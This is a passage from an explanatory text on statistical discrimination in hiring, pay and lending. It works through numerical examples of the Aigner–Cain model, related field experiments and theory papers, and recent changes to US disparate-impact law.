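| Highest scores, with the four-fifths rule | 10.4% | 13.0% | 113.3 |
| Highest scores, with equal rates | 11.7% | 11.7% | 113.4 |
| Highest predicted ability | 14.4% | 9.0% | 113.6 |

Selecting by raw score admits too many B workers whose scores overstate their ability. A quota replaces some of them with A workers whose scores are slightly lower but more reliable, which moves the selection towards what a fully informed employer would choose. The quota therefore helps group A, which has the more reliable test. An employer who already corrects for noise would lose 0.1 by adopting equal hiring rates, and group B would gain places. Emelianov and colleagues note that quotas may not help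 if the selector already takes group membership into account.

The gain here is only 0.4 points. Gains in their simulations were sometimes as high as 40 percent, but they measured quality on a scale where the average applicant scores 1 and the standard deviation is also 1. On that scale, the running example gains less than 2 percent. Their noise levels also differed much more between groups than in the running example. In one case, the errors had standard deviations of 0.2 and 3, which means reliabilities of about 0.96 and 0.1. A selector who took only the very highest scores then chose almost entirely from the group with the less reliable test, and average quality rose as the number of places grew and a few well-measured candidates got in.

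They also considered two-step selection, such as a shortlist followed by an interview that reveals true ability. A quota on the shortlist raises final quality if the shortlist is barely longer than the number of places, or if it includes more than half of the applicants. Between those lengths, it can lower quality, by up to 2 percent in their simulations. The quota can even make final acceptance rates less equal than they would be without it.

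The proofs assume that the groups are equally able. To see what happens otherwise, Emelianov and colleagues treated the grades of 384,977 students in an Indian university entrance exam as true ability and added random error, with a standard deviation up to ten times as large for women as for men. Selecting men and women at equal rates raised the quality of a small selection by up to about 30 percent when the error for women was much larger. When the errors were similar, equal rates lowered it by about 2 percent, because a larger share of the men than of the women had very high grades. Since the error was simulated, the results show how sensitive the theorem is to its assumption, but not how accurately the exam measures men and women.

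### How carefully employers read applications

Reliability has so far been treated as a fixed property of a test, but employers partly choose it. An employer who reads a CV closely learns more than one who only glances at the name, but close reading is worth the time only if it might change the decision.

Suppose an employer believes that group A has an average ability of 100 and group B an average of 95. The employer knows only an applicant's group until it reads the application, which gives a score with a reliability of 0.8 for either group. With a cutoff of 110, the employer rejects every unread application. Reading is useful when it identifies someone above the cutoff, and it adds an average of 0.59 points per A application and 0.17 per B application. If reading costs the equivalent of 0.3 points per application, the employer reads only the A applications and accepts 13.2 percent of them.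 It rejects all B applicants, although 4.7 percent of them would have passed if the employer had read their applications.

With a cutoff of 85, the employer accepts every unread application, so reading is useful when it identifies someone who is not good enough. The gain from reading is now 0.17 for an A application and 0.59 for a B application, so the employer reads only the B applications and rejects 13.2 percent of them. It accepts all the A workers, although reading their applications would have ruled out 4.7 percent. The uneven reading hurts B workers in both markets, because more information about a group raises the share that passes a cutoff above the group's average and lowers the share that passes a cutoff below it.

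In *Attention Discrimination* (2016), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues proposed a theory of this kind, calling selective markets "cherry-picking" and lenient ones "lemon-dropping". Their 2014 working paper describes three field experiments in which they sent emails from fictitious applicants, as in résumé audits, but also recorded whether anyone clicked a link to read more.

They treated the Czech rental market as lenient. Between December 2009 and August 2010 they answered 1,800 advertisements for small flats, mostly in Prague, using a common Czech name, a Vietnamese-sounding name or a Roma-sounding name. When the email gave no other information, landlords invited 78 percent of applicants with the Czech name to a viewing and 41 percent of the others. In another version, the email linked to a personal website where the landlord could uncover details such as the applicant's job and education.

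The job markets were much more selective. In 2012 the researchers applied for 274 Czech jobs in sales, customer service and office work, and employers offered interviews to 14 percent of the applicants with the Czech name and 6 percent of those with minority names. In 2013 they applied for 745 jobs in Germany under German and Turkish names. The CV link in these applications led to an error message, so that the researchers could see which employers would write back to ask for the CV again.

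| What the recipient did | Majority name | Minority name |
|---|---|---|
| Czech landlord opened the website | 33% | 41% |
| Czech employer opened the CV | 63% | 47% (Vietnamese), 66% (Roma) |
| German employer tried to open the CV | 81% | 75% (Turkish) |
| German employer asked for the CV again | 31% | 19% (Turkish) |

Landlords looked more closely at minority applicants and employers mostly looked less closely, as the theory predicts. German employers also read less about applicants who mentioned that they had been looking for work for 18 months, so the effect isn't limited to ethnicity. Roma applicants for Czech jobs don't fit the pattern, because employers invited fewer of them than of the majority applicants but opened their CVs just as often.

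The rental market is also a less clear example of leniency than the name suggests. Landlords invited fewer than half of the minority applicants they knew nothing about, which suggests they thought the average minority applicant was slightly below their standard. In the model of Bartoš and colleagues, this is a mixed case, where landlords still read more about minority applicants, but the extra reading helps them. Consistent with this, the gap in invitations shrank from 37 to 23 percentage points when the website was available. A sentence in the email saying the applicant had a steady job and a college degree raised invitations for minority applicants by 15 points and made no difference for the majority applicant.

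Comparing rental and job applications can't isolate the effect of selectivity, because landlords and employers want different things from an applicant. Bartoš and colleagues acknowledge this but consider selectivity the simplest explanation. Their model also implies that hiding an applicant's group until the employer has finished reading the application would help the disadvantaged group, but they did not test this.

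These experiments suggest that employers in selective markets may read less about people they expect to reject. In the Aigner–Cain model, this could make scores less reliable for one group even if the test itself is equally good for both.

### Applicants who choose their signals

Applicants can also respond to a cutoff, for instance by practising for the test. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, modelled a score that measures effort plus noise. Effort is easier for abler applicants but makes no one more able, as in Spence's theory of schooling. The selector sees the score and approves everyone above some standard, but would reject everyone if there were no scores.

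Si and Zhou proved that the selector's gain rises with the test's precision at first, then falls once the test is precise enough. They call this the "pitfall of precision". With a more precise test, fewer applicants who made no effort get in by luck, and fewer who made an effort fail by bad luck. But effort also becomes less risky, so some applicants who aren't good enough start to find it worthwhile.

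In one numerical example, ability is spread evenly between 5 and 15, and the selector gains from approving anyone above 11 and loses from approving anyone below. Approval adds 1 to any applicant's payoff, and each unit of effort subtracts 1 divided by the applicant's ability. The equations imply that, as the noise disappears, everyone with an ability above about 7.8 makes the effort and gets approved. That is 72 percent of applicants, and almost half of them are below 11. The selector gains 0.28 per applicant, compared with 0.8 from approving only those above 11.

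The selector could do better by setting a standard that takes enough effort to deter everyone below 11. But once applicants have made their efforts, the selector has no reason to stick to it. If only good applicants try, a score just below the standard probably belongs to a good applicant who had bad luck, so the selector will want to approve that person too. Applicants foresee this, and the less able ones start to try. Si and Zhou showed that the pitfall disappears if the selector can commit to a standard in advance.

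They also compare two equally able groups, both with tests precise enough for the pitfall to apply but with more noise for group B. The selector approves a smaller share of B applicants, as in the Aigner–Cain model with a high cutoff. Yet a selector who could invite just one application, before seeing any scores, would prefer one from group B, because fewer weak B applicants make the effort to look strong. A college might therefore recruit actively from a group and then reject a larger share of its applicants, without any change in its attitude towards the group.

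It is hard to judge how far this applies to real selection, because the theorem concerns tests above some level of precision and nobody has measured whether actual tests reach it. The pitfall also comes from applicants switching abruptly from no effort to a lot of effort. In another model that Si and Zhou describe, where everyone tries a little harder as precision rises, a more precise test makes scores more informative and there is no pitfall. They offer college admissions as a motivating case, but they note that competition for a fixed number of places partly commits the selector, and commitment removes the problem. The pitfall should therefore matter more where the selector can approve as many people as it likes, as a lender can.

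## When average ability differs between groups

So far, groups A and B have mostly had the same average ability. Phelps usually assumed that the averages differed, and Aigner and Cain considered that case near the end of their paper. To isolate the effect of this difference, suppose that the test now has a reliability of 0.5 for both groups and that ability has a standard deviation of 10 in both, but that average ability is 100 in group A and 95 in group B. The 5-point difference is an assumption, like the earlier differences in reliability, and does not describe any real group. Ability here means what workers can do when they apply for a job, after the effects of upbringing and schooling, not inborn talent.

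Employers who pay predicted ability now use these pay lines:

Group A: pay = 50 + 0.5y

Group B: pay = 47.5 + 0.5y

The lines are parallel, so at every score a B worker earns 2.5 less than an A worker. A worker who scores 110 earns 105 in group A and 102.5 in group B. That score is 10 points above A's average and 15 above B's, and in both cases the employer attributes half of the difference to luck. A B worker must score 5 points higher than an A worker to earn the same.

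Equation 6 gives average pay at each level of true ability. Subtracting B's average from A's leaves

(1 − γ)(α_A − α_B) = 0.5 × 5 = 2.5

Workers with an ability of 110 therefore earn 105 on average in group A and 102.5 in group B. This gap arises only if the test is imperfect and the groups' average abilities differ. It would be 1 at a reliability of 0.8 and 5, the full difference in averages, at a reliability of 0.

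Under Aigner and Cain's definition, this gap is not group discrimination, because each group's average pay matches its average ability. The usual statistical check would suggest that it is. An economist who compared A and B workers with the same score would find an unexplained pay gap of 2.5, and would find the same gap between workers of equal true ability if true ability could be measured. A pay gap that remains after adjusting for test scores or schooling therefore does not prove that employers pay a group less than it produces.

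Selective jobs magnify the difference. About 15.9 percent of A workers and 6.7 percent of B workers have ability above 110, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. If employers accept only workers with predicted ability above 110, they hire 7.9 percent of group A and 1.7 percent of group B, a ratio of 4.6 to 1.

### Discrimination before the labour market

Aigner and Cain attributed such a difference in average ability to schooling and other treatment before workers entered the labour market. They thought paying B workers less because of this difference was no more discriminatory than paying people less because they have less experience.

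The comparison with experience is incomplete. Suppose bad schools took 10 points of ability from half of the B workers and did not harm the rest, lowering the group's average by 5. If employers put half the weight on the score and half on the group mean, their estimate of a badly schooled worker's ability falls by 5 points because of the lower score and 2.5 because of the lower group mean. Their estimate of a well-schooled B worker's ability also falls by 2.5, so the unharmed half of the group bears a quarter of the total loss. Employers treat inexperienced workers in a similar way, but those workers leave that category as they gain experience, while B workers stay in their group.

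In this example, schools cause the loss and employers' pay rules spread it across group B. With a perfect test, badly schooled workers would lose the full 10 and the others would lose nothing. Employers who use the group mean reduce the loss for badly schooled workers at the expense of B workers who did well despite worse odds.

Aigner and Cain also doubted that unequal averages and equal reliability would occur together. If the two groups have equal "raw-labor" abilities, the higher average must come from extra schooling or training, and there is no reason to expect these to leave the spread of ability unchanged. Suppose both groups start with an average of 95 and a standard deviation of 10, and good schools then add 10 points to a random half of group A. A's average rises to 100 and its variance from 100 to 125, which raises the test's reliability for group A from 0.5 to about 0.56. The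 pay gap between A and B workers with the same score then grows with the score, from 1.4 at a score of 80 to 3.6 at 120.

That resembles the pattern Aigner and Cain saw in wage studies, where the white advantage grew with schooling and experience. The two lines cross only at a score of about 55, which almost nobody gets, so employers would hardly ever pay a B worker more than an A worker with the same score. Aigner and Cain's model with a risk discount produces this result only if the discount is very large. Unequal schooling therefore fits both observations more easily, although the pay gap it produces does not count as group discrimination by their definition. The result depends on how schooling differs. If bad schools instead take 10 points from a random half of group B, B's scores become more reliable than A's, and the gap shrinks as scores rise.

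### Is the employer innocent?

Donohue (2005), in *The Law and Economics of Antidiscrimination Law*, identifies four types of reasons people discriminate: they dislike a group, they cater to other people's dislike, they gain by keeping a group down, or they find that a trait helps them reach a legitimate goal. The employer in this model has only the last reason. It is harder to say whether that reason justifies discrimination when the trait is informative only because of earlier injustice.

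In the employer's defense, it did not run the schools. An employer who paid B workers on A's line would lose 2.5 on each of them and have a reason to hire fewer. The cost would fall most heavily on firms that employ many B workers, whereas governments can improve schools and spread the cost over all taxpayers. Equal pay at each score would also take money from A workers, most of whom had no say in how B workers were schooled.

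A critic can accept all this and still object that an able B worker who produces 110 should be paid the same as an A worker of the same ability, who also produces 110. This B worker is asking for equal pay for equal output, not for the employer to compensate for bad schools. The argument from competition is also limited, because a law that binds every firm removes much of the disadvantage that a single firm would face if it ignored group averages while its rivals used them.

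Employers may also help to preserve the difference in average ability. Pay does not have this effect when the pay lines are parallel, because an extra point of ability raises expected pay by 0.5 in both groups. A cutoff can have this effect because it changes how much workers gain from training. If employers require a predicted ability of 110, an A worker needs a score of 120 and a B worker needs 125. Training that raises ability from 100 to 105 then raises an A worker's chance of acceptance from 2.3 to 6.7 percent and a B worker's from 0.6 to 2.3 percent, a gain of 4.4 percentage points for the A worker and 1.7 for the B worker. The same training helps a B worker more than an equally able A worker only if their ability is already above 120. If B workers train less as a result, employers' decisions help to cause the later difference in averages.

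Each firm's share in that effect is tiny, so blaming a particular employer for it seems wrong. A rule for all employers is easier to defend, especially for selective jobs and jobs that build skills. The defence of the employer also assumes that the 5-point difference exists and is as large as employers believe, but employers can be wrong about groups.

### A rule that ignores group membership

Suppose the law forbids employers to use group membership, and that the two groups are equally large. Employers now need one pay line for everybody. The average score is 97.5. The difference in averages adds 6.25 to the variance of ability in the combined workforce, which becomes 106.25, and the variance of scores becomes 206.25. The slope that predicts best is 106.25/206.25, or about 0.515, so

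pay = 97.5 + 0.515(y − 97.5)

A worker who scores 110 now earns about 103.9 in either group. This is 1.1 below an A worker's expected ability of 105 and 1.4 above a B worker's expected ability of 102.5. The slope is slightly steeper than 0.5 because a high score is also weak evidence that the worker belongs to group A, which the employer is not allowed to ask about. Group-blind risk scores, which combine many inputs, can carry much more information about group membership.

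| | Group-aware | Group-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at a score of 110, group A | 105 | 103.9 |
| Pay at a score of 110, group B | 102.5 | 103.9 |
| Average pay, group A | 100 | 98.8 |
| Average pay, group B | 95 | 96.2 |
| Average pay at an ability of 110, group A | 105 | 103.9 |
| Average pay at an ability of 110, group B | 102.5 | 103.9 |
| Standard deviation of the prediction error | 7.07 | 7.18 |

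The group-blind rule meets the same-score and same-ability standards, but not the same-prediction standard. Under this rule, each A worker loses 1.2 on average and each B worker gains 1.2, which is group discrimination against A by Aigner and Cain's definition. If B workers were a tenth of the workforce, each would gain 2.2 on average and each A worker would lose 0.25.

Donohue quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who holds that treating everyone equally has a downside because it ignores real differences. In this example the loss of accuracy is small, since the typical error grows by less than 2 percent. Enforcement is the bigger difficulty. If an A worker and a B worker have the same score and the same wage, the A worker is still worth 2.5 more to the employer. A rule about pay alone would therefore tempt employers to hire fewer B workers, so it has to be combined with a rule about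 hiring.

The next table shows hiring when employers fill the same number of places under each method, about 4.8 percent of all applicants.

| What employers use | A accepted | B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Score and group, reliability 0.5 | 7.9% | 1.7% |
| Score and group, reliability 0.8 | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| True ability | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| Score alone, reliability 0.8 | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| Score alone, reliability 0.5 | 6.5% | 3.1% |

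A more reliable test helps group B if employers use group membership to predict ability, and hurts it if they don't. When the test is noisy, employers who use group membership predict abilities closer to each group's own average, which is lower for B, while employers who ignore it predict abilities closer to a common average. At a reliability of 0.5, ignoring group membership lowers the average ability of those accepted from 113.1 to 112.9. This assumes that the test is equally reliable for both groups.

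Employers who may not ask about group membership can often still ask for an address. Suppose that 80 percent of A workers and 20 percent of B workers live in the north of a town. If employers predict ability from score and neighbourhood, a worker who scores 110 earns about 104.6 in the north and 103.1 in the south. The gap in average pay between the groups is 5 under the group-aware rule, 2.6 with the score alone, and 3.4 with the score and the neighbourhood. A workers in the south are paid less because they live among B workers. A ban on using group membership therefore does not settle which other predictors employers may use.

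### What US law says about using group membership

The main federal law against job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. According to Donohue, courts test for "disparate treatment", or intentional discrimination, by asking whether the employer would have treated the person differently without the trait. The employer in the model would, since a B worker who scores 110 earns 102.5 but would earn 105 as a member of group A. Accurate averages do not excuse the employer. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles employer that charged women about 15 percent more than men for the same monthly pension, although women do live longer on average.

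The Civil Rights Act of 1991 went further, forbidding employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests because of any of the five traits. Congress was targeting the practice of ranking candidates within their ethnic groups, which favoured minority candidates, but the ban rules out the group-aware formula whether it lowers B workers' predictions or raises them. It would also stop an employer from adding 10 points to B scores to undo the constant bias that Aigner and Cain thought inconsequential.

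There are narrow exceptions. According to Donohue, courts let private employers give some preference by race or sex where their workforce shows a manifest imbalance and the preference does not unduly burden others. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since rescinded its guidelines on affirmative action. According to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*, the agency argued that the guidelines created unequal standards for majority-group employees.

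The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars creditors from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and a few other factors, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Regulation B, which implements the Act, lets lenders with a statistically sound credit-scoring system use age as a predictor, provided that they treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as well as the age group the system favours most. In the model's terms, lenders may give 25-year-olds and 45-year-olds different group means. The regulation makes no such allowance for race or sex.

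Title VII and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act therefore both require something close to the group-blind rule. Employers and lenders may use a person's own score, even if an earlier injustice lowered it, but may not mark the person down further because of their group.

### Disparate impact

A group-blind rule can still accept one group at a much lower rate than another. In the example where employers use only the score and its reliability is 0.5, they accept 3.1 percent of group B and 6.5 percent of group A. B's rate is 48 percent of A's, well below the four-fifths guideline.

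The Supreme Court created the doctrine of disparate impact for such cases in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department until 1965, and then required a high-school diploma or passing test scores for better jobs. The Court noted that Black people in North Carolina had long received an inferior education in segregated schools. It held that employers, whatever their intentions, may not use requirements that disproportionately exclude a group unless the requirements relate to the job. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. If workers show that a practice has a disproportionate effect, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the workers can win by pointing to a less harmful alternative.

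In the model, the test predicts output equally well for both groups, so the employer could probably defend it. Disparate impact law therefore does not hold the employer responsible for unequal schooling itself. It targets requirements that reflect unequal schooling without predicting performance, and proxies such as the address in the earlier example, if they add little accuracy. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, makes the same point about AI systems that screen job applicants, arguing that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

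Opponents say that disparate-impact doctrine pushes employers to decide by race. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave this reason when it stopped bringing such cases. The model gives the worry some support. An employer who wanted to reach the four-fifths level without using different cutoffs for each group would have to replace the test with one whose reliability is only about 0.05, which is close to choosing at random. The law does not require that level, but an employer whose rate falls below it must justify the test. The incentive to stay above it therefore depends on how hard courts make that justification.

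On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability and to remove it from their regulations. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so the effect varies by field.

As of December 2026, workers can still sue under Title VII's disparate-impact provisions, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing them. AGG describes an EEOC enforcement plan that prioritizes disparate treatment and moves away from disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long found Title VII's disparate-treatment and disparate-impact provisions compatible, and that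 the department had relied on a concurring opinion that no other justice joined. They also objected to the department's position that courts should presume selection procedures to be job-related. That presumption would make the employer's defence in the example almost automatic.

By early December the EEOC had approved a final rule rescinding its employee selection guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the agency had projected in its agenda that the change would take effect in January 2027, and had stated there that it would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. Without the guidelines, employers lose a familiar explanation of how to validate a test, but the statute still requires tests to be job-related.

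In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, has gone furthest. On 22 April 2026 it published a final rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule, which takes effect on 21 July 2026, also restricts for-profit lenders' special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, one of the few places where lenders could openly consider race or sex.

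Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington on 27 May, arguing that the bureau exceeded its authority, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. They did not seek an injunction to stop the rule from taking effect, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). No court is known to have ruled on either suit by early December. Even if the plaintiffs win, the Act protects lenders who relied in good faith on the regulation while it was in force.

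In 2015 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and that decision stands. The Act covers mortgages, so mortgage lenders can still face these claims. The CFPB now says such claims are unavailable against lenders offering car loans or credit cards.

States can also act on their own. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general stated in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and health care, and said they would continue to enforce them (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). An employer's or lender's legal exposure therefore now depends partly on where its applicants live.

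## Whether employers' beliefs about groups are accurate

Suppose employers still believe that average ability is 100 in group A and 95 in group B, but it is 100 in both. The test has a reliability of 0.5 for each group. Employers use the same pay lines as if the difference were real, so B workers earn 97.5 on average but produce 100. This is group discrimination by Aigner and Cain's definition, although the same pay lines did not produce it when the 5-point difference was real.

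In general, if employers believe that a group's average ability is m when it is really α, the group's average pay is

(1 − γ)m + γα

The group loses (1 − γ)(α − m), which is 2.5 here and would be 1 if the reliability γ were 0.8. Economists now call discrimination based on mistaken beliefs about a group inaccurate statistical discrimination.

### The argument from competition

Aigner and Cain expected competition to correct such errors, because employers who predict workers' output badly lose business to rivals who predict it better. In the example, an employer who knows the truth can hire B workers at 98 and gain 2 on each.

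The argument requires some current or potential employer to have more accurate beliefs. In a footnote, Aigner and Cain conceded that a mistaken pay policy could survive if "all current and potential employers made the same error". If every employer believes that B's average is 95, none has a reason to offer more, and B's average pay stays at 97.5. They also noted that an error has the same effect as a distaste for a group. An employer who undervalues the average B worker by 2.5 bids the same as an accurate employer whose distaste for employing B workers equals that amount.

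Aigner and Cain also relied on Michael Spence, who had concluded that employers' beliefs in equilibrium match what they observe in the market. This conclusion assumes that neither group of workers is completely isolated from employers. At the end of their paper, Aigner and Cain acknowledged that they had "downplayed" systematic underrating of a group and said it might persist in combination with other factors.

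### Votes on a mathematics website

Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, looked for false beliefs on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a website where users post questions and answers and vote on each other's posts. Votes add up to a public reputation score, with 5 points for an upvote on a question and 10 for an upvote on an answer.

The researchers wrote 280 original questions, mostly at university level, and posted each from a different account. Half of the accounts were new, and research assistants had built up the other half to at least 100 points, which put them in the top quarter of users. The researchers then randomly reassigned the usernames on the established accounts so that men's and women's names had equally good records. They also posted 140 answers from other new accounts, and the writers did not know whether their answers would appear under a man's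 or a woman's name.

| Type of post | Average points, woman's name | Average points, man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Question from a new account | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Answer from a new account | 4.6 | 3.2 (difference not significant) |
| Question from an established account | 7.0 | 3.9 |

Voters marked down women's questions but not their answers. This is evidence against simple distaste, because a voter who disliked rewarding women would have marked down both. Judging whether a question is interesting or useful is more subjective than checking whether an answer is correct, so it leaves more room for assumptions about the person asking.

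The reversal of the bias on established accounts is evidence that some voters' beliefs were false. Suppose all voters thought women on the site were weaker at mathematics, and all knew that the others thought so. A woman would then need a better question than a man to earn the same votes, and later voters would allow for that. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg prove that in this case the bias would shrink as her reputation grew but would never reverse. It can reverse if some voters think women are weaker and others disagree but know about the bias. Voters in the second group infer that a woman with a high reputation was judged more strictly, so they favour her. Since the two groups disagree about women's average ability, at least one of them must be wrong.

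The false belief could also be about other voters' prejudices instead of women's ability, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. Data on ordinary users did not support two other explanations, that weaker women leave the site sooner than weaker men or that women's ability varies by a different amount than men's. The gap on new accounts is a little over half an upvote per question, based on 135 questions. Nobody on the site loses money by misjudging a question, so the experiment does not test Aigner and Cain's claim about competition.

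### Wage offers to strangers

Economists have seldom checked whether beliefs are accurate. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2019, published in a journal in 2025), Bohren, Haggag and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination from ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 102 found discrimination and 49 tested whether it came from distaste or from statistical reasoning. Only 11 mentioned that beliefs might be wrong, and 7 tested whether they were.

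Assuming that employers' beliefs are accurate can lead economists to mistake false beliefs for prejudice. An economist who finds that B workers produce 100 and earn 97.5, and who assumes that employers know this, has to conclude that employers dislike B workers. False beliefs would produce the same figures, as Aigner and Cain's footnote implies. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues prove that the usual comparison of treatment with outcomes overstates prejudice when false beliefs increase discrimination, and understates prejudice when they reduce discrimination.

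They then ran an experiment that let them measure beliefs directly. They recruited 589 people in the United States and India through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to answer 50 mathematics questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each saw 20 worker profiles, which listed things like age, gender, country and favourite film, and stated the most they would pay for each worker. The computer drew a random price for one of these workers. If the employer's offer was higher, the employer paid that price and received a cent for each question the worker had answered correctly, so it was best to offer exactly what they thought the worker was worth.

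| | Gap in wage offers (cents) | Gap in correct answers | Gap employers believed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian workers minus American workers | 2.1 | −0.7 (not significant) | 2.7 |
| Men minus women | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

Employers offered Indian workers more than Americans, although the Indian workers answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Employers believed that the Indian workers would answer 2.7 more questions correctly, which is more than enough to explain the offers. An analysis that assumed accurate beliefs would instead have attributed the offers to prejudice against Americans. The scores describe the people who signed up for this task, not men, women, Indians or Americans in general.

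The researchers next told the employers each group's true average and showed them ten more profiles. The premium for Indian workers fell by half, to about 1.1 cents. Employers had underestimated the difference between men and women among these particular workers, so that gap grew by 0.6 cents, though the change was only weakly significant.

Offers also moved in the direction expected if employers had been misinformed. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues argue that people whose beliefs serve as an excuse for dislike would be less likely to adjust. But they did not measure beliefs again afterwards, and some employers may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted.

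Every number in the table is compatible with Aigner and Cain's 1977 argument, because the participants were amateurs who hired strangers for a few cents and got no feedback between offers, whereas the argument concerns employers who have had time to learn from the market or be driven out of it. The more serious challenge is that employers may not learn from the market.

### Learning only from the people one hires

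In the Aigner–Cain model, an employer who believes that group B's productivity averages 95 when it actually averages 100 can discover the error from test scores, since B applicants score 100 on average. But an employer who trusts its belief more than the test may decide that the test overstates B workers' productivity by 5 points. Only the workers' performance on the job can then show whether the belief or the test is right, and an employer sees this only for those it hires.

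If the employer hires B workers regardless of score, they produce 2.5 more on average than it predicted. Individual output varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 7, so the employer needs about 32 hires before the surplus is twice its standard error. If it hires only workers with a predicted ability above 110, the false belief also raises the score a B worker needs from 120 to 125, which cuts the share of B applicants who pass from 7.9 to 3.9 percent. The employer then needs about 830 B applicants to make 32 hires. A large company could get that many in a year, but a small one might never reach that number.

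In *Endogenous Learning and the Persistence of Employer Biases in the Labor Market*, Lepage (2020) models employers who start without any bias. Each employer hires one worker at a time, without a test, from either group A, whose average productivity it knows, or group B, whose average productivity it has to learn. Its first guess about group B is right on average but uncertain.

Suppose that B workers produce 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the employer's first guess is 100, give or take 5. If its first B worker produces 85, it lowers its estimate to 97. If the next produces 90, it lowers the estimate to about 96. If B workers cost 98, the employer now expects to lose about 2 on each. It may still hire another, because learning more about the group could raise its later profits, but after enough bad luck it will hire only A workers. It then stops learning about group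 B, and its estimate stays too low.

When lucky early hires lead an employer to overestimate a group, the error corrects itself. An employer whose first two B workers produce 115 and 110 estimates the group's average at about 104, so it hires more of them, and their output brings the estimate back towards the true average of 100. An underestimate can last, although every employer reasons correctly from its own experience.

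Lepage proves that in the long run, employers who keep hiring B workers learn the truth about the group, while the others go on underrating it. Employers with the highest opinion of B workers hire them first, and the wage has to fall until enough employers are willing to hire all of them. It can stay below what B workers produce. This outcome is much like that of Becker's theory, where the least prejudiced employers hire the B workers, except that no one in Lepage's model dislikes either group. Spence's condition that no group be completely isolated from employers is too weak to rule out mistaken beliefs, because they can persist when many individual employers have stopped hiring from the group.

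In this theory, an employer with accurate beliefs cannot take over the market, because each employer hires only one worker. Lepage argues that the discrimination can survive competition even if biased employers go out of business more often. New firms also have no experience with B workers, so a few unlucky hires can mislead them too.

The weakest assumption in Lepage's theory is probably that employers learn about a group only from their own hires. An employer who heard how B workers do elsewhere, or wondered why its rivals keep paying them 98, would realise that it had been unlucky with its own. The theory therefore fits best where firms are small, outsiders can't easily see workers' output and few applicants come from the group. It also gives a reason to expect that making employers hire from a group for a while would have lasting effects, because those hires would give employers the evidence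 they lack.

### When better information lowers pay

Escudé and colleagues devote most of their 2026 paper to the exception in Aigner and Cain's footnote, where all firms share the same false belief. They study how a group's average pay changes when firms get better information about its individual members.

In the simplest example, a worker is either a high type, who produces 1, or a low type, who produces nothing. Suppose half of a group are high types, but firms believe 70 percent are. If firms have no information about individual workers, they pay everyone 0.7. If they can identify each worker's type, they pay half the workers 1 and the rest nothing, an average of 0.5. Perfect information lowers the group's average pay because firms had overestimated its share of high types.

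A group can then earn less on average even though firms think more highly of it and have better information about its workers. Suppose half of each group are high types, who produce 1, and the rest produce 0. Firms believe that the share of high types is 70 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B. They can see exactly what each A worker can do and nothing about individual B workers. A workers earn 0.5 on average, and B workers earn 0.6.

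Better information also places workers in jobs that suit them, as described earlier. Escudé and colleagues prove that the total change in average pay is the sum of two effects, one from job assignment and one from correcting the false belief. The job-assignment effect is never negative. Correcting the belief raises the pay of a group that firms underrate and lowers the pay of one that they overrate, provided that abler workers produce more in every job and that better signals point to abler workers.

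They illustrate this with two jobs. A high-type worker produces 1 in the demanding job and 0.75 in the easy one, while a low-type worker produces 0 in the demanding job and 0.25 in the easy one. The table compares no information with full information.

| | Group that firms underrate | Group that firms overrate |
|---|---|---|
| True share of high types | 75% | 25% |
| Share firms believe in | 25% | 75% |
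| Average pay with no information | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Change from correcting the belief | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| Change from better job assignment | +0.1875 | +0.1875 |
| Average pay with full information | 0.8125 | 0.4375 |

With no information, firms put the whole underrated group in the easy job and the whole overrated group in the demanding one. Full information moves the high types of the underrated group up and the low types of the overrated group down, and both moves raise output by the same amount. The overrated group loses more when firms stop overestimating it than it gains from better placement.

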